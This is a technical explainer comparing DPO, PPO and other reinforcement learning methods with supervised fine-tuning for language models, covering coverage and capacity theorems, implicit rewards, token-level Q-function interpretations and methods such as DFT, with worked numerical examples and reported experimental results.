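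Perfect optimisation doesn't guarantee a good policy if the pairs leave out answers that the policy could write. In the earlier toy case, with rewards of 1 and 0 and a β of 1, the best policy gives the two answers probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Suppose there is also a third answer that appears in no pair and that the reference model writes once in a million attempts. A policy that gives the three answers probabilities of 0.073, 0.027 and 0.9 has the same DPO loss as the best policy, because the first answer is still 2.7 times as probable as the second.

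PPO with a KL penalty would settle on mostly sampling the third answer only if the reward model gave that answer a score of about 16.6, compared with 1 for the good answer. The penalty for this policy would be about 12.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this weakness into a theorem about coverage, which describes how well the reference model's answers represent those of another policy. They measure it by the largest ratio π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over all answers, so a low number means good coverage. If a learned reward has a mean squared error of ε on the reference model's answers, the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times

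C · √ε

For DPO, C is the largest ratio that any policy could reach. For reinforcement learning, C counts only policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R / β, where R is the largest absolute score the reward model can give. C is therefore never larger for reinforcement learning than for DPO, and it can be much smaller. Without full coverage, DPO has no guarantee. Its implicit reward can be almost exact on every answer the reference model generates while the policy puts a little probability on an answer the reference model never generates, which makes the KL divergence infinite.

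Real language models give every text some probability, so the infinite case is an idealisation. The bound for reinforcement learning can also be very loose. With scores between −1 and 1 and a β of 0.1, it allows a KL divergence of 20, which is enough for a policy to put all its probability on an answer that the reference model writes about twice in a billion attempts. The theorem shows that reinforcement learning has the better worst case, but not how large the difference is in practice.

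The coverage theorem is compatible with the equivalence theorem. When no pair contains the third answer, many policies fit the data equally well, and a reward model with unlimited scores could also rate that answer far too highly. Song and colleagues assume the scores are bounded, which developers often ensure by clipping or normalising them. DPO's implicit reward has no natural bound.

To test whether the missing penalty matters, they added one to DPO. Their method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), trains on the usual preference pairs but computes a KL penalty on answers the policy has just generated, which need no labels. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with three random seeds for each setting, and GPT-4 judged the summaries.

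| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The penalty raised the win rate by 4.3 points in the smaller model and 6.1 points in the larger one. HyPO also beat DPO on a chat benchmark in a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, where only the last four layers were trained. After correction for answer length, HyPO scored 30.7% and DPO 28.4%. The weakness therefore isn't confined to small models. HyPO's win rates on summaries were still lower than those published for PPO, so the missing penalty probably explains only part of the gap between DPO and PPO.

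### When the policy or the reward model is too limited

The theorem about matching classes also fails when only one of the two networks can represent the function it has to learn. Shi and colleagues construct an example with three answers. A and B each have a reward of 1, C has a reward of 0, and the reference model gives each answer a probability of one third. Suppose the policy network can only produce distributions in which C's log-probability lies halfway between A's and B's. It then can't make both A and B more probable than C.

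Reinforcement learning with the correct reward puts nearly all the probability on one of the two good answers and very little on the other. DPO is trained to fit every comparison. Raising A's probability above C's improves the fit to one comparison, but it also pushes B's probability below C's, which worsens the fit to another comparison by more. DPO's loss is lowest when all three answers keep a probability of one third, however small β is.

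In the reverse case, the policy can represent any distribution, but the reward model can only give C a score halfway between A's and B's. The reward model then fits the comparisons best by giving all three answers the same score, so reinforcement learning has nothing to learn from. DPO doesn't use the reward model and finds the best policy. The values below are the expected reward minus the KL penalty, with β = 0.1.

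| Method | Limited policy, accurate reward model | Unlimited policy, limited reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| DPO | 0.67 | 0.96 |

An untrained policy scores 0.67 and the best possible policy scores 0.96. Shi and colleagues prove that when the policy is limited, sampling new pairs during training (online DPO) can produce the same poor policy as offline DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to imitate the reinforcement learning objective. If both networks are limited in different ways, either DPO or reinforcement learning can perform better.

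They tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, on a dataset of safe and unsafe answers. Another GPT-2 Large model defined the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layer block and its output. Reinforcement learning beat online DPO when the policy was limited and the reward was exact. Online DPO won when only the reward model was limited. It also won when both were limited, which they attribute to the reward model being too weak.

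This is the most direct evidence here on whether a limited policy favours DPO, and it suggests the opposite when the reward is accurate. But it comes from one dataset and three seeds. Freezing layers is also an imperfect substitute for using a smaller model, because the frozen layers keep what they learnt in pretraining.

Greater capacity has a drawback when data is scarce, since a larger class of models takes more data to search. Shi and colleagues summarise bounds that Nika and colleagues derived in 2024 for simple linear models. In these bounds, the error due to limited data is of the order of √(d_R / n) for reinforcement learning and d_P / n for DPO, where d_R and d_P are the numbers of parameters in the reward model and the policy, and n is the number of pairs.

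With 20,000 pairs, a policy of 100 parameters and a reward model of 10,000, these expressions come to 0.71 for reinforcement learning and 0.005 for DPO. Swapping the sizes gives 0.07 and 0.5. The calculation favours DPO when the policy is small and the reward model is large, because DPO then has fewer parameters to estimate. It ignores constant factors and assumes that both classes are large enough for the task. It is also of little use for pretrained networks, which have learned a great deal before training on any pairs and so may need far fewer pairs than their parameter counts suggest.

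### When judging is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues propose another reason why reinforcement learning might do better. Judging an answer can be simpler than writing one, so a reward model may need fewer examples than a policy. In their example of a maze, judging a path requires checking only that it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, while walking the maze requires knowing the best direction in every cell.

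Suppose a maze has 100 cells, and only the goal's position is unknown. There are 100 possible goals, so a learner has only 100 reward functions to choose from, each with its own best policy. But a learner that searches directly over policies, considering every way of assigning one of four directions to each cell, has 4¹⁰⁰ to choose from. In textbook bounds, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The natural logarithms are 4.6 and 139, so the direct search needs about 30 times as many examples.

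In this account, the reward model learns a simple reward from the pairs, and reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for it. The two stages therefore search only policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO searches all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO would reach the same result if its search were limited to the same policies, but they know of no practical way to limit it without first training a reward model.

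The argument also assumes that training tends to find simple functions and needs fewer examples to find them than to find complex ones. Developers often build the reward model from the same network as the policy, so it can represent just as many functions and would otherwise have no advantage. There is evidence that neural networks tend to find simple functions, though researchers disagree about why.

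Shi and colleagues give a mathematical example of the same idea. A reward model gives a finished answer one score. A policy generates the first token before the rest exists, so its probability for that token must reflect the rewards of everything that could follow. A simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy. In their task, answers have two tokens, and the first token's reward depends on k of d features. With n preference pairs, the learned reward's error can fall in proportion to k · log(d) / n, but DPO's error can't fall faster than d / n. For 10 relevant features out of 1,000, these rates are about 69 / n and 1,000 / n, so DPO would need about 14 times as many pairs to reach the same error, ignoring constant factors.

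The practical advantage is less certain than this suggests. The lower bound for DPO applies only with roughly d² pairs or more, which is a million in the example. The more accurate way to learn the reward is to search over subsets of features, which is not generally feasible. The efficient alternative has a guaranteed error of about √(69 / 1,000,000) = 0.008 with a million pairs, compared with 0.001 for DPO. The experiments support the idea better than the proof does. Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs and found that a separate reward model learnt preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did when pairs were scarce.

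Swamy and colleagues also looked for the advantage in trained policies, using Pythia models that summarised Reddit posts. They used the DPO loss for both offline and online training, so the loss could not explain any difference. They trained a reward model from the same SFT model and on the same preference pairs as offline DPO. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a new pair. The later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates against human summaries, as judged by GPT-4o.

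| Training | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 6.4 points at 1.4 billion parameters and 5.9 points at 2.8 billion when both started from the same SFT model and took the same number of steps. The advantage is almost the same at both sizes, although two sizes this close together can't establish a trend. Online DPO gained this advantage without any new human labels, which contradicts the tie that the equivalence theorem predicts for matching classes. It tests the same step as PPO, training a reward model and then using it to label new answers, although the two algorithms are different.

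Swamy and colleagues considered several other explanations for online DPO's advantage. Nearly tripling the number of pairs by adding new prompts raised win rates by only 0.5 points at 1.4 billion parameters and 0.4 points at 2.8 billion, so having more pairs does not seem to explain it. Online DPO also raised the offline DPO model's win rate from 56.8% to 65.2% when all the original pairs came from the SFT model, so the advantage does not seem to depend on a reward model making better use of varied data.

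They also tested whether summaries are easier to judge than to write. The policy wrote up to 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model picked one. With a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model picked about as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter one, but making the policy larger improved the summaries. This fits the idea that judging summaries requires less capacity than writing them.

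If that idea explains online DPO's advantage, the advantage should disappear on tasks where writing is as easy as judging. For two-word summaries, online DPO raised the offline model's win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%, far less than its 9.6-point gain on full summaries. In another test, the reward measured how many words a summary shared, in order, with a human summary that the model never saw. Online DPO scored 0.352, slightly below offline DPO's 0.354, while a second pass of offline training scored 0.358.

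Both outcomes match the prediction, but other explanations could also account for them. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so the original pairs cover them much better, and the coverage theorem also implies a smaller gap. In the word-overlap test, the reward model had to predict how well a summary matched an unseen text. If its predictions were poor, training on its labels would not help under any theory. The experiments are good evidence that a separate reward model can be worth training, but they don't isolate the reason.

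### What the theorems imply for a small policy

Size and structure are not competing explanations in any of these results. A small policy network can represent only a limited class of policies, so the capacity theorem applies to it more often than to a large one. The table shows which method each result favours when the policy is small and the reward model is large.

| Ideal condition that fails | Method favoured | What the advantage depends on |
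|---|---|---|
| The pairs cover the possible answers | Reinforcement learning | The reward model's scores stay within a reasonable range |
| The policy can represent the best distribution | Reinforcement learning | The reward model is accurate |
| Judging is as hard as writing | Reinforcement learning | Training finds the simple reward |
| There are enough pairs | DPO, in linear models | The reward model has more parameters to learn than the policy |
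| Optimisation is perfect | DPO, if good answers are rare | The pairs contain good answers |

The last row comes from the vanishing gradients described earlier, which affect reinforcement learning but not DPO's first updates. The coverage, capacity and judging arguments assume that reinforcement learning finds the best policy for its reward, but a small model that hardly ever writes a good answer may never find it. Small size can harm DPO by limiting what the policy can represent, and it can harm reinforcement learning by making good answers rare. Which effect is larger depends on the task and on how the model was prepared.

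This suggests that reinforcement learning should do well in a small model if the reward is accurate and SFT has already raised the success rate. The experiments by Xiong and colleagues meet both conditions, and GRPO beat DPO at 1.5 billion parameters. Their result fits the theory but can't confirm it, because GRPO also used a program to check its new answers.

The dialogue experiment does not clearly meet either condition. Its teacher models were at least twenty times as large as the 135-million-parameter policy, but rewards such as word overlap did not measure what the dialogue test measured. This resembles Shi and colleagues' case of a limited reward model, in which DPO has the advantage at any policy size. A fairer test would train a reward model on the 18,000 pairs of real and random replies and then use it for PPO. If DPO still won clearly, the cause would more likely be PPO's difficulty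 in training such a small model.

In practice, the reward model is often smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's use of a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. This difference in size favours DPO only if the smaller model can't represent the reward, and the summarisation experiments suggest that it can for some tasks.

### PPO and DPO in larger models

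The best-known comparison of the two methods, from 2024, counts against the idea that DPO is better at every size. Xu and colleagues tested PPO and DPO on tasks ranging from dialogue to programming, with models of up to 34 billion parameters, and PPO beat the other methods in every case. The models are now old, but if DPO had a general structural advantage, it should have won with them too.

Part of their explanation is that DPO can exploit answers outside the training data, as in the example with the uncovered third answer. They constructed a case in which DPO picks an answer that reinforcement learning would never give, and argued that the solutions of reinforcement learning are a subset of DPO's. Song and colleagues point out that this construction allows DPO's implicit reward to be wrong by any amount. They prove a similar result even when the implicit reward is accurate on the answers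 the data covers.

The settings for PPO were also important. As Shi and colleagues summarise the study, PPO consistently beat DPO when it combined three techniques:

- normalising the advantages, which means rescaling them so that one batch doesn't produce much larger updates than another
- using large batches, which average out more of the noise from sampling
- letting the reference model slowly follow the policy instead of keeping it frozen

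The last technique changes the optimisation problem as well as the training. It measures the KL penalty against a reference model that is updated during training, so the policy can move further from its starting point for the same penalty. DPO with a frozen reference model doesn't allow this, and the equivalence theorem doesn't cover a comparison between the two. Some of PPO's lead may therefore come from a looser constraint.

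A poorly tuned PPO run can lose to DPO at any size, which supports the earlier doubts about the PPO settings in the dialogue experiment.

Shi and colleagues describe the results on safety and programming as a comparison between DPO and reinforcement learning with a perfect reward signal. That signal gives PPO correct feedback even on answers that are not in the preference pairs. So PPO's lead on those tasks is good evidence that reinforcement learning uses an accurate reward, but weaker evidence that it would beat DPO if both had the same information.

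Another 2024 comparison, by Ivison and colleagues, used the Tulu 2 family of models. According to Shi and colleagues, it shows that reinforcement learning can beat DPO when the reward model is good. They also suggest that DPO may have beaten PPO in the original DPO paper because the reward model was too weak, since it started from GPT-2 Large and was trained for only three passes over the data. They made this argument after the results were known, and neither study varied the strength of the reward model to test it.

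According to the theory, reinforcement learning should lose some of its advantage as the policy grows, because the policy's limited capacity should matter less. Tang and colleagues found that the advantage declined slowly between 770 million and 11 billion parameters. Xiong and colleagues found no decline between 1.5 and 8 billion, but their program for checking answers gave GRPO an advantage that doesn't depend on the policy's capacity.

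## What does reward mean when training uses no reinforcement learning?

DPO has an implicit reward, although nobody gives the model a reward during training. Both are true because "reward" has several meanings, and a method can have a reward in one sense but not in another. Researchers have also described SFT and even pretraining as forms of reinforcement learning. Some of these descriptions explain results or suggest better training methods, while others only rename a familiar quantity.

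### Four meanings of the word

A reward can be a number that is an input to training and scales an update, as in PPO. PPO's reward for an answer is usually the reward model's score minus the KL penalty, so if the score is 1.2, the log-ratio is 3 and β is 0.1, the reward is 1.2 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.9.

A reward can also be a function that represents someone's preferences. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people's choices depend on such a function. A reward model is an estimate of this unobserved function.

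In DPO, "reward" usually means a score that researchers compute from the trained policy. They can compute it for any answer, including answers not used in training.

In the last sense, a model has a reward if it represents some quantity and chooses its outputs because it expects them to increase that quantity. We can't tell from a training method's formula whether the trained model does this, so the table covers only the other three meanings.

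| Method | Number received during training | Function representing preferences | Score computed from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | Yes, if the reward model learned from people's judgements | β · log(π / π_ref) |
| DPO | No | Assumed to lie behind the labels | β · log(π / π_ref) |
| SimPO | No | Assumed to lie behind the labels | (β / length) · log π |
| SFT | No | Only if the demonstrators wrote better answers more often | log π, or its change since pretraining |
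| Pretraining | No | Only if the authors of the text wrote better passages more often | log π |

DPO's weight σ(−margin) also scales each update, but it reflects how badly the policy orders the pair, not how good either answer is.

### Why the DPO reward is not unique

In the earlier toy case with β = 1 and two equally likely answers, A and B, three different reward functions lead to the same preferences and the same best policy.

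| Reward function | Reward of A | Reward of B | Chance that A beats B | Best policy's probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Original plus 5 | 6 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| DPO's implicit reward | 0.38 | −0.62 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The preferences stay the same because the difference between the rewards is 1 in every row. The best policy stays the same because adding 5 to both rewards multiplies both products π_ref · exp(r / β) and their sum Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels.

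In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues prove this for any function of the prompt, f(x). The amount added can differ between prompts but must be the same for every answer to a given prompt. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by such a function.

DPO always produces the member of each equivalent group for which π_ref · exp(r / β) sums to one. In the example, the sum is 0.5 · exp(0.38) + 0.5 · exp(−0.62) = 0.73 + 0.27 = 1. This condition makes the policy a valid probability distribution, but it doesn't reflect anyone's preferences.

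Implicit rewards therefore can't be used to compare answers to different prompts. If the two answers to an easy question deserve rewards of 10 and 9, and the two answers to a hard one deserve 1 and 0, DPO can assign 0.38 and −0.62 in both cases. A good answer can also have a low implicit reward. If the reference model already gives the better answer a probability of 0.99, the best policy for rewards of 1 and 0 raises that probability only to 0.996, and the answer's implicit reward is 0.006.

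The added constant doesn't change the best policy, but it can still matter during reinforcement learning. With rewards of 6 and 5 and no baseline, every update pushes strongly towards the sampled answer, and only slightly more strongly when that answer is A. Rafailov and colleagues point out that updates can then have high variance and make training unstable. PPO uses a value function to remove the constant, whereas in DPO it cancels when the two answers are compared.

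### Every policy is optimal for some reward

A more serious objection is that having an implicit reward is trivial. Take any policy π and any reference model that gives every answer a probability above zero, and define the reward as β · log(π / π_ref). The formula for the best policy then gives

π_ref · exp(log(π / π_ref)) = π

and Z(x) is 1, since the probabilities of π already add up to one. So π is the best policy for this reward, however π came about. The argument works equally well for a network with random weights.

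Suppose a model answers "What is 17 + 25?" with 42 one time in ten and with 43 the rest of the time. If the reference model gives each answer a probability of 0.5 and β is 1, the implicit reward is −1.61 for 42 and 0.59 for 43, which favours the wrong answer. If the reference model instead gives 42 a probability of 0.05 and 43 a probability of 0.95, the rewards for the same model behaviour are 0.69 and −0.05, which favours the right answer.

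Saying only that a model "has an implicit reward" does not distinguish it from other language models, because every language model defines an implicit reward model. Proponents of the idea accept this fact. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* starts from it and asks why implicit reward models tend to generalise worse than separately trained ones.

The answer to the objection is that an implicit reward can make testable predictions. Someone who fixes the reference model in advance can compute the scores of two new answers and check whether people prefer the one with the higher score. A network with random weights should be right about half the time. In the experiment by Liu, Liu and Cohan described earlier, a DPO model's implicit reward was right clearly more often than that on held-out pairs. Agreement with the training pairs would have been much weaker evidence, because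 DPO adjusts the policy until the scores fit those pairs.

### Reading the model's outputs as a Q-function

The original derivation of DPO treats a whole answer as one action, but a language model chooses one token at a time. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived the same loss for single tokens. They use two standard quantities from reinforcement learning:

- The value V(s) of a partial answer s is the most that a policy can still earn from there, after paying the KL penalty.
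- The Q-function Q(s, a) is the amount it can still earn if the next token is a.

The best policy for a KL-penalised objective gives each token the probability

π*(a | s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β )

A language model has the same form. It computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, takes the exponential of each score, and divides each exponential by the sum of them all to get the token's probability. One can therefore read the logits multiplied by β as a Q-function, and β times the logarithm of the sum as the value.

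Q includes the value of the next partial answer, so the reward of a single token can be worked out from Q. In terms of the policy, the result is

β · log( π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) = r(s, a) + V(next partial answer) − V(s)

Summing this equation over an answer's tokens cancels every value except the prompt's. That value then cancels between the two answers of a pair, as Z(x) did, so the DPO loss is unchanged.

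To see what the single-token scores mean, suppose an answer has two tokens, A or B followed by C or D. The reference model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and β is 1. The answer AC earns a reward of 2, and the other answers earn 0. The value is then 0.95 at the start, 1.43 after A and 0 after B. In the best policy, the log-ratio of A is 1.43 − 0.95 = 0.48, and the log-ratio of C after A is 2 − 1.43 = 0.57. Token A gets a positive score even though it earns no reward itself, because it makes the reward more likely.

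In reinforcement learning, credit assignment means working out which parts of an output earned the reward. To see whether DPO learns to do this, Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, then changed the salary and the position in a correct summary of a post about a job offer. DPO's implicit reward for each token is based on the log-ratio between the trained model's probability and the reference model's. These log-ratios changed mainly at the wrong tokens. This is encouraging because the training labels apply only to whole summaries, but the evidence is a few examples that the researchers inspected by eye.

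The token-level reading also allows more reward functions that lead to the same best policy. For whole answers, we can add a different constant for each prompt without changing that policy. For tokens, we can assign any number Φ to each partial answer and add Φ(next partial answer) − Φ(current partial answer) to each token's reward. In the example, a reward of 2 for the last token leads to the same policy as rewards of 0.48 and 0.57 for the two tokens. We therefore can't tell from the log-ratios which tokens the annotators cared about, only how a consistent policy would spread the credit.

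The objection about triviality applies here too. Rafailov and colleagues write that a language model is always the optimal Q-function for some reward, though that reward may not be smooth or well behaved. So calling the logits a Q-function does not show that the model plans ahead or estimates future rewards.

The most probable answer under an ideal DPO policy is also the one with the highest total reward after subtracting the penalty for leaving the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues searched for such answers with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step. With five beams, the win rate on 256 Reddit posts rose by 10 to 15%. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which they interpret as the search exploiting errors in the learned reward.

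They also use this reading to explain why the chosen answers can become less likely during DPO. The average log-ratio over answers generated by the reference model equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the two models differ. In the two-answer example, it is (0.38 − 0.62) / 2 = −0.12. If developers made the reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen answers, those answers are typical of its output, so their log-ratios should fall on average. But the equation holds for any change to the policy, good or bad, and doesn't determine what happens to a particular answer, so it only supplements the earlier explanation based on similar answers.

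PPO and DPO also use their rewards differently during training. PPO keeps its reward function fixed, and its policy gradually approaches the best one for that function. DPO changes the implicit reward and the policy together, so at every step the policy is the best one for the current implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues therefore write that DPO "does not train a policy to maximize reward".

### Supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient

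One can also write SFT as reinforcement learning. The basic reinforcement learning update, the policy gradient, samples answers from the policy and averages

reward · ∇ log π(y | x)

SFT uses ∇ log π(y* | x) instead, where y* is the demonstrated answer, and samples nothing. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite this as an average over answers from the policy. Give an answer a reward of 1 if it matches y* exactly and 0 otherwise. The policy writes y* with probability π(y* | x), so the average would be too small by that factor. Multiplying each sampled answer by the importance weight 1 / π(y | x) corrects it:

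SFT update = average over answers from π of [ 1 / π(y | x) ] · [ 1 if y = y*, otherwise 0 ] · ∇ log π(y | x)

For example, suppose the model writes the demonstrated answer with probability 0.01. In 1,000 samples, the answer appears about ten times, each time with an importance weight of 100. The weights add up to about 1,000, an average of 1 per sample, as in SFT. Without the importance weight, the average would be 0.01.

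SFT can teach a small model an answer it would almost never write because the importance weight, which reinforcement learning lacks, exactly offsets the answer's rarity. This explains the hundredfold difference between the two gradients in the earlier toy model of vanishing gradients.

The reward in this formula adds no information, though, because a reward of 1 means only that the answer is in the dataset. If the demonstration gave 43 as the answer to 17 + 25, the formula would give 43 a reward of 1.

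Researchers also split the formula into a reward and a weight in different ways. Wu and colleagues keep the two factors separate. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2026) combines them into one implicit reward, which would be 100 in the example. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) has no importance weight, because it takes the answers from the dataset and sets their advantage to 1. All three describe the same update, so the size of the "reward" depends on the notation.

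Some papers infer from the importance weight that SFT is unstable. *GFT* (2026) calls SFT a "degenerate RL setting" with a very sparse reward and high variance. An estimate based on sampled answers would have high variance, but SFT computes the update for the demonstrated answer directly, without sampling.

Wu and colleagues also write that the gradient becomes excessively large when the model gives the demonstrated answer a low probability. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) gives the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit as the model's probability for that token, minus 1 if that token is the demonstrated one. The size of this gradient cannot exceed 1, so an unlikely demonstrated token gets a strong but limited update. For example, if the token has a probability of 0.01, its logit has a gradient of −0.99.

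SFT still differs from reinforcement learning after the rewriting. During SFT, the model predicts each token from the demonstrated tokens before it, not from tokens it has written itself. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* points out that averaging over the model's own choices for the next token does not change this. SFT therefore never trains the model to continue after one of its own mistakes, whereas reinforcement learning routinely does.

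### What follows for training

Wu and colleagues used the rewriting to change SFT. Their method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), cancels the importance weight by multiplying each token's loss by the probability the model gives to that token:

DFT loss = −Σ [ π(token) ] · log π(token)

The square brackets mean that training treats the probability as a fixed number when computing the gradient. A demonstrated token with a probability of 0.9 keeps 90% of its SFT update, while one with a probability of 0.01 keeps 1%.

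Five models were trained on 100,000 mathematics solutions and tested on five sets of problems. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Math, 1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math, 7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeekMath, 7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |

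DFT beat SFT in every model, by 13.6 points in the smallest one but by only 1.4 points in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Earlier training in mathematics seems to matter more than size here, because the Qwen models had already learned a lot of it. Part of the gain may also come from how the test sampled answers. The models sampled from their unmodified probabilities, and DFT makes already likely tokens even likelier, which reduces random errors.

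DFT lacks SFT's ability to teach answers that the model initially rates as improbable. On a dataset of factual questions, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Wu and colleagues explain that DFT reinforces answers to which the model already assigns high probability. In this respect it resembles reinforcement learning with a sparse reward.

The theory doesn't fully explain DFT's success either. The version that worked weights each token separately, but the importance weight in the derivation applies to a whole answer, so the direct correction would multiply the loss by the whole answer's probability. For a 500-token solution with a probability of 0.9 per token, that factor is 0.9⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²³, which leaves almost nothing to learn from. Wu and colleagues tried this whole-answer version on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and it scored 15.8%, no better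 than before training.

*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) also treats SFT as a policy gradient, but its method is almost the opposite of DFT. It describes SFT as lacking a baseline and adds one, the model's current chance of solving the problem. A demonstration's advantage is then 1 minus that chance, so problems the model solves nine times in ten get a weight of 0.1, and those it almost never solves get a weight close to 1. DFT instead gives the least weight to text to which the model assigns low probability. Writing SFT as reinforcement learning suggests that its weights could be changed, but doesn't determine how.

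*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* proves that DFT optimises a tighter lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective than SFT does. It also finds that the DFT policy moves further and further from the reference model during training. It reports that DFT helps in certain reasoning domains but is unstable in other tasks.

Wu and colleagues also compared DFT with a preference optimisation method, DPO, and two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model wrote four answers to each of 100,000 problems, and a program marked them. DFT trained on the roughly 140,000 correct answers and DPO on 100,000 pairs of correct and incorrect ones, while PPO and GRPO trained on new answers generated during training. DFT scored 35.4%, GRPO 32.0%, PPO 28.7%, ordinary SFT on the correct answers 24.0% and DPO 23.2%.

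In this experiment, DFT beat GRPO without using rejected answers or exploration, which suggests that how good answers are weighted can matter as much as either. However, the learning rate was fifty times higher for DFT than for DPO, PPO and GRPO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. DFT also benefited from an explicit reward, since the program's checks determined which answers it trained on.

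### Filtering as a reward

The reward is more meaningful when someone has filtered the data by quality. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) defines the reward as 1 if an answer passes the filter and 0 if it fails. Unlike a reward for exactly matching one demonstration, this reward applies to any good answer and reflects a judgement about quality.

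They first write the expected reward as an average over answers from the reference model, the source of the data before filtering:

expected reward = average of (π / π_ref) · reward

Any positive number z is at least 1 + log z, so replacing the ratio with 1 plus its logarithm gives a lower bound on the expected reward. The part of this bound that depends on the policy is the average of reward · log π, which is the SFT objective on the answers that passed. SFT on filtered data therefore raises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective.

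Suppose 20% of the reference model's answers pass, and training multiplies the probability of each passing answer by the same factor c. The bound is then 0.2 · (1 + log c).

| Factor | Expected reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

The bound is exact at the start of training and loosens as the policy moves away from the reference model. This explains why SFT on filtered data can work as a simple form of reinforcement learning, and why it should work best while the policy is still close to the source of the data. The explanation doesn't depend on model size. Failed answers have a reward of 0 and drop out of the objective, so unlike DPO and GRPO, SFT can't learn which mistakes to avoid.

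To tighten the bound, Qin and Springenberg weight each answer by q / π_ref, where q is a distribution that follows the policy during training. If q follows the policy too closely, a few answers can get extreme weights, so they limit the weights. Their method scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, or 20 of its 30 problems, and beat ordinary SFT on the same data.

### Pretraining as inverse reinforcement learning

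Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, assuming the behaviour is close to optimal for that reward. Applied to language, it infers a reward that would lead people to write the text they wrote.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reformulated an inverse reinforcement learning method as next-token prediction with an extra term that links the predictions at successive tokens. This term changes the training, so their method is more than a new description of SFT.

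Other versions are closer to SFT than they look. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) derives an update that raises the log-ratio of the demonstrated answer and lowers that of an answer the model has just written. This resembles DPO with the model's own answer as the rejected one. But the average of ∇ log π over answers sampled from the policy is zero. For example, if a policy writes one answer with probability p = σ(z) and another with probability 1 − p, the gradients with respect to z are 1 − p and −p, and their average is p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0. So if every update uses a new sample, the term for the model's own answer averages to zero, leaving the ordinary SFT update.

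Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, apply the idea to next-token prediction in general, including pretraining. They start from an established method of inverse reinforcement learning that looks for the Q-function that best explains a fixed dataset. Its objective turns out to be the log-likelihood of the data under a policy with that Q-function, which is what next-token prediction already maximises. The logits of a trained language model are therefore a solution, and one can compute a reward for each token from them. Li and colleagues call it the endogenous reward. For a complete answer, it equals

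α · log π(y | x) + V(x)

where α plays the role of β and V(x) depends only on the prompt. V(x) cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt, so the answer with the higher endogenous reward is simply the more probable one. To this extent, the endogenous reward is a new name for log-probability.

To explain why log-probability might measure quality, the derivation also assumes that the people who wrote the training text produced better passages more often, in proportion to exp(reward / α). This is plausible for carefully selected demonstrations but much less so for text from the web. If a common misconception appears three times as often as the correct statement and α is 1, the misconception's reward is higher by log 3, or about 1.10. Li and colleagues warn that training on the endogenous reward could amplify a model's biases.

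They also prove that the preferences implied by the endogenous reward differ from the true ones by at most αHε / 2, where H is the answer length in tokens and ε is the largest error in any token's log-probability. The difference can never exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing once it reaches 1, as it does with α = 1, answers of 200 tokens and a largest error of only 0.01.

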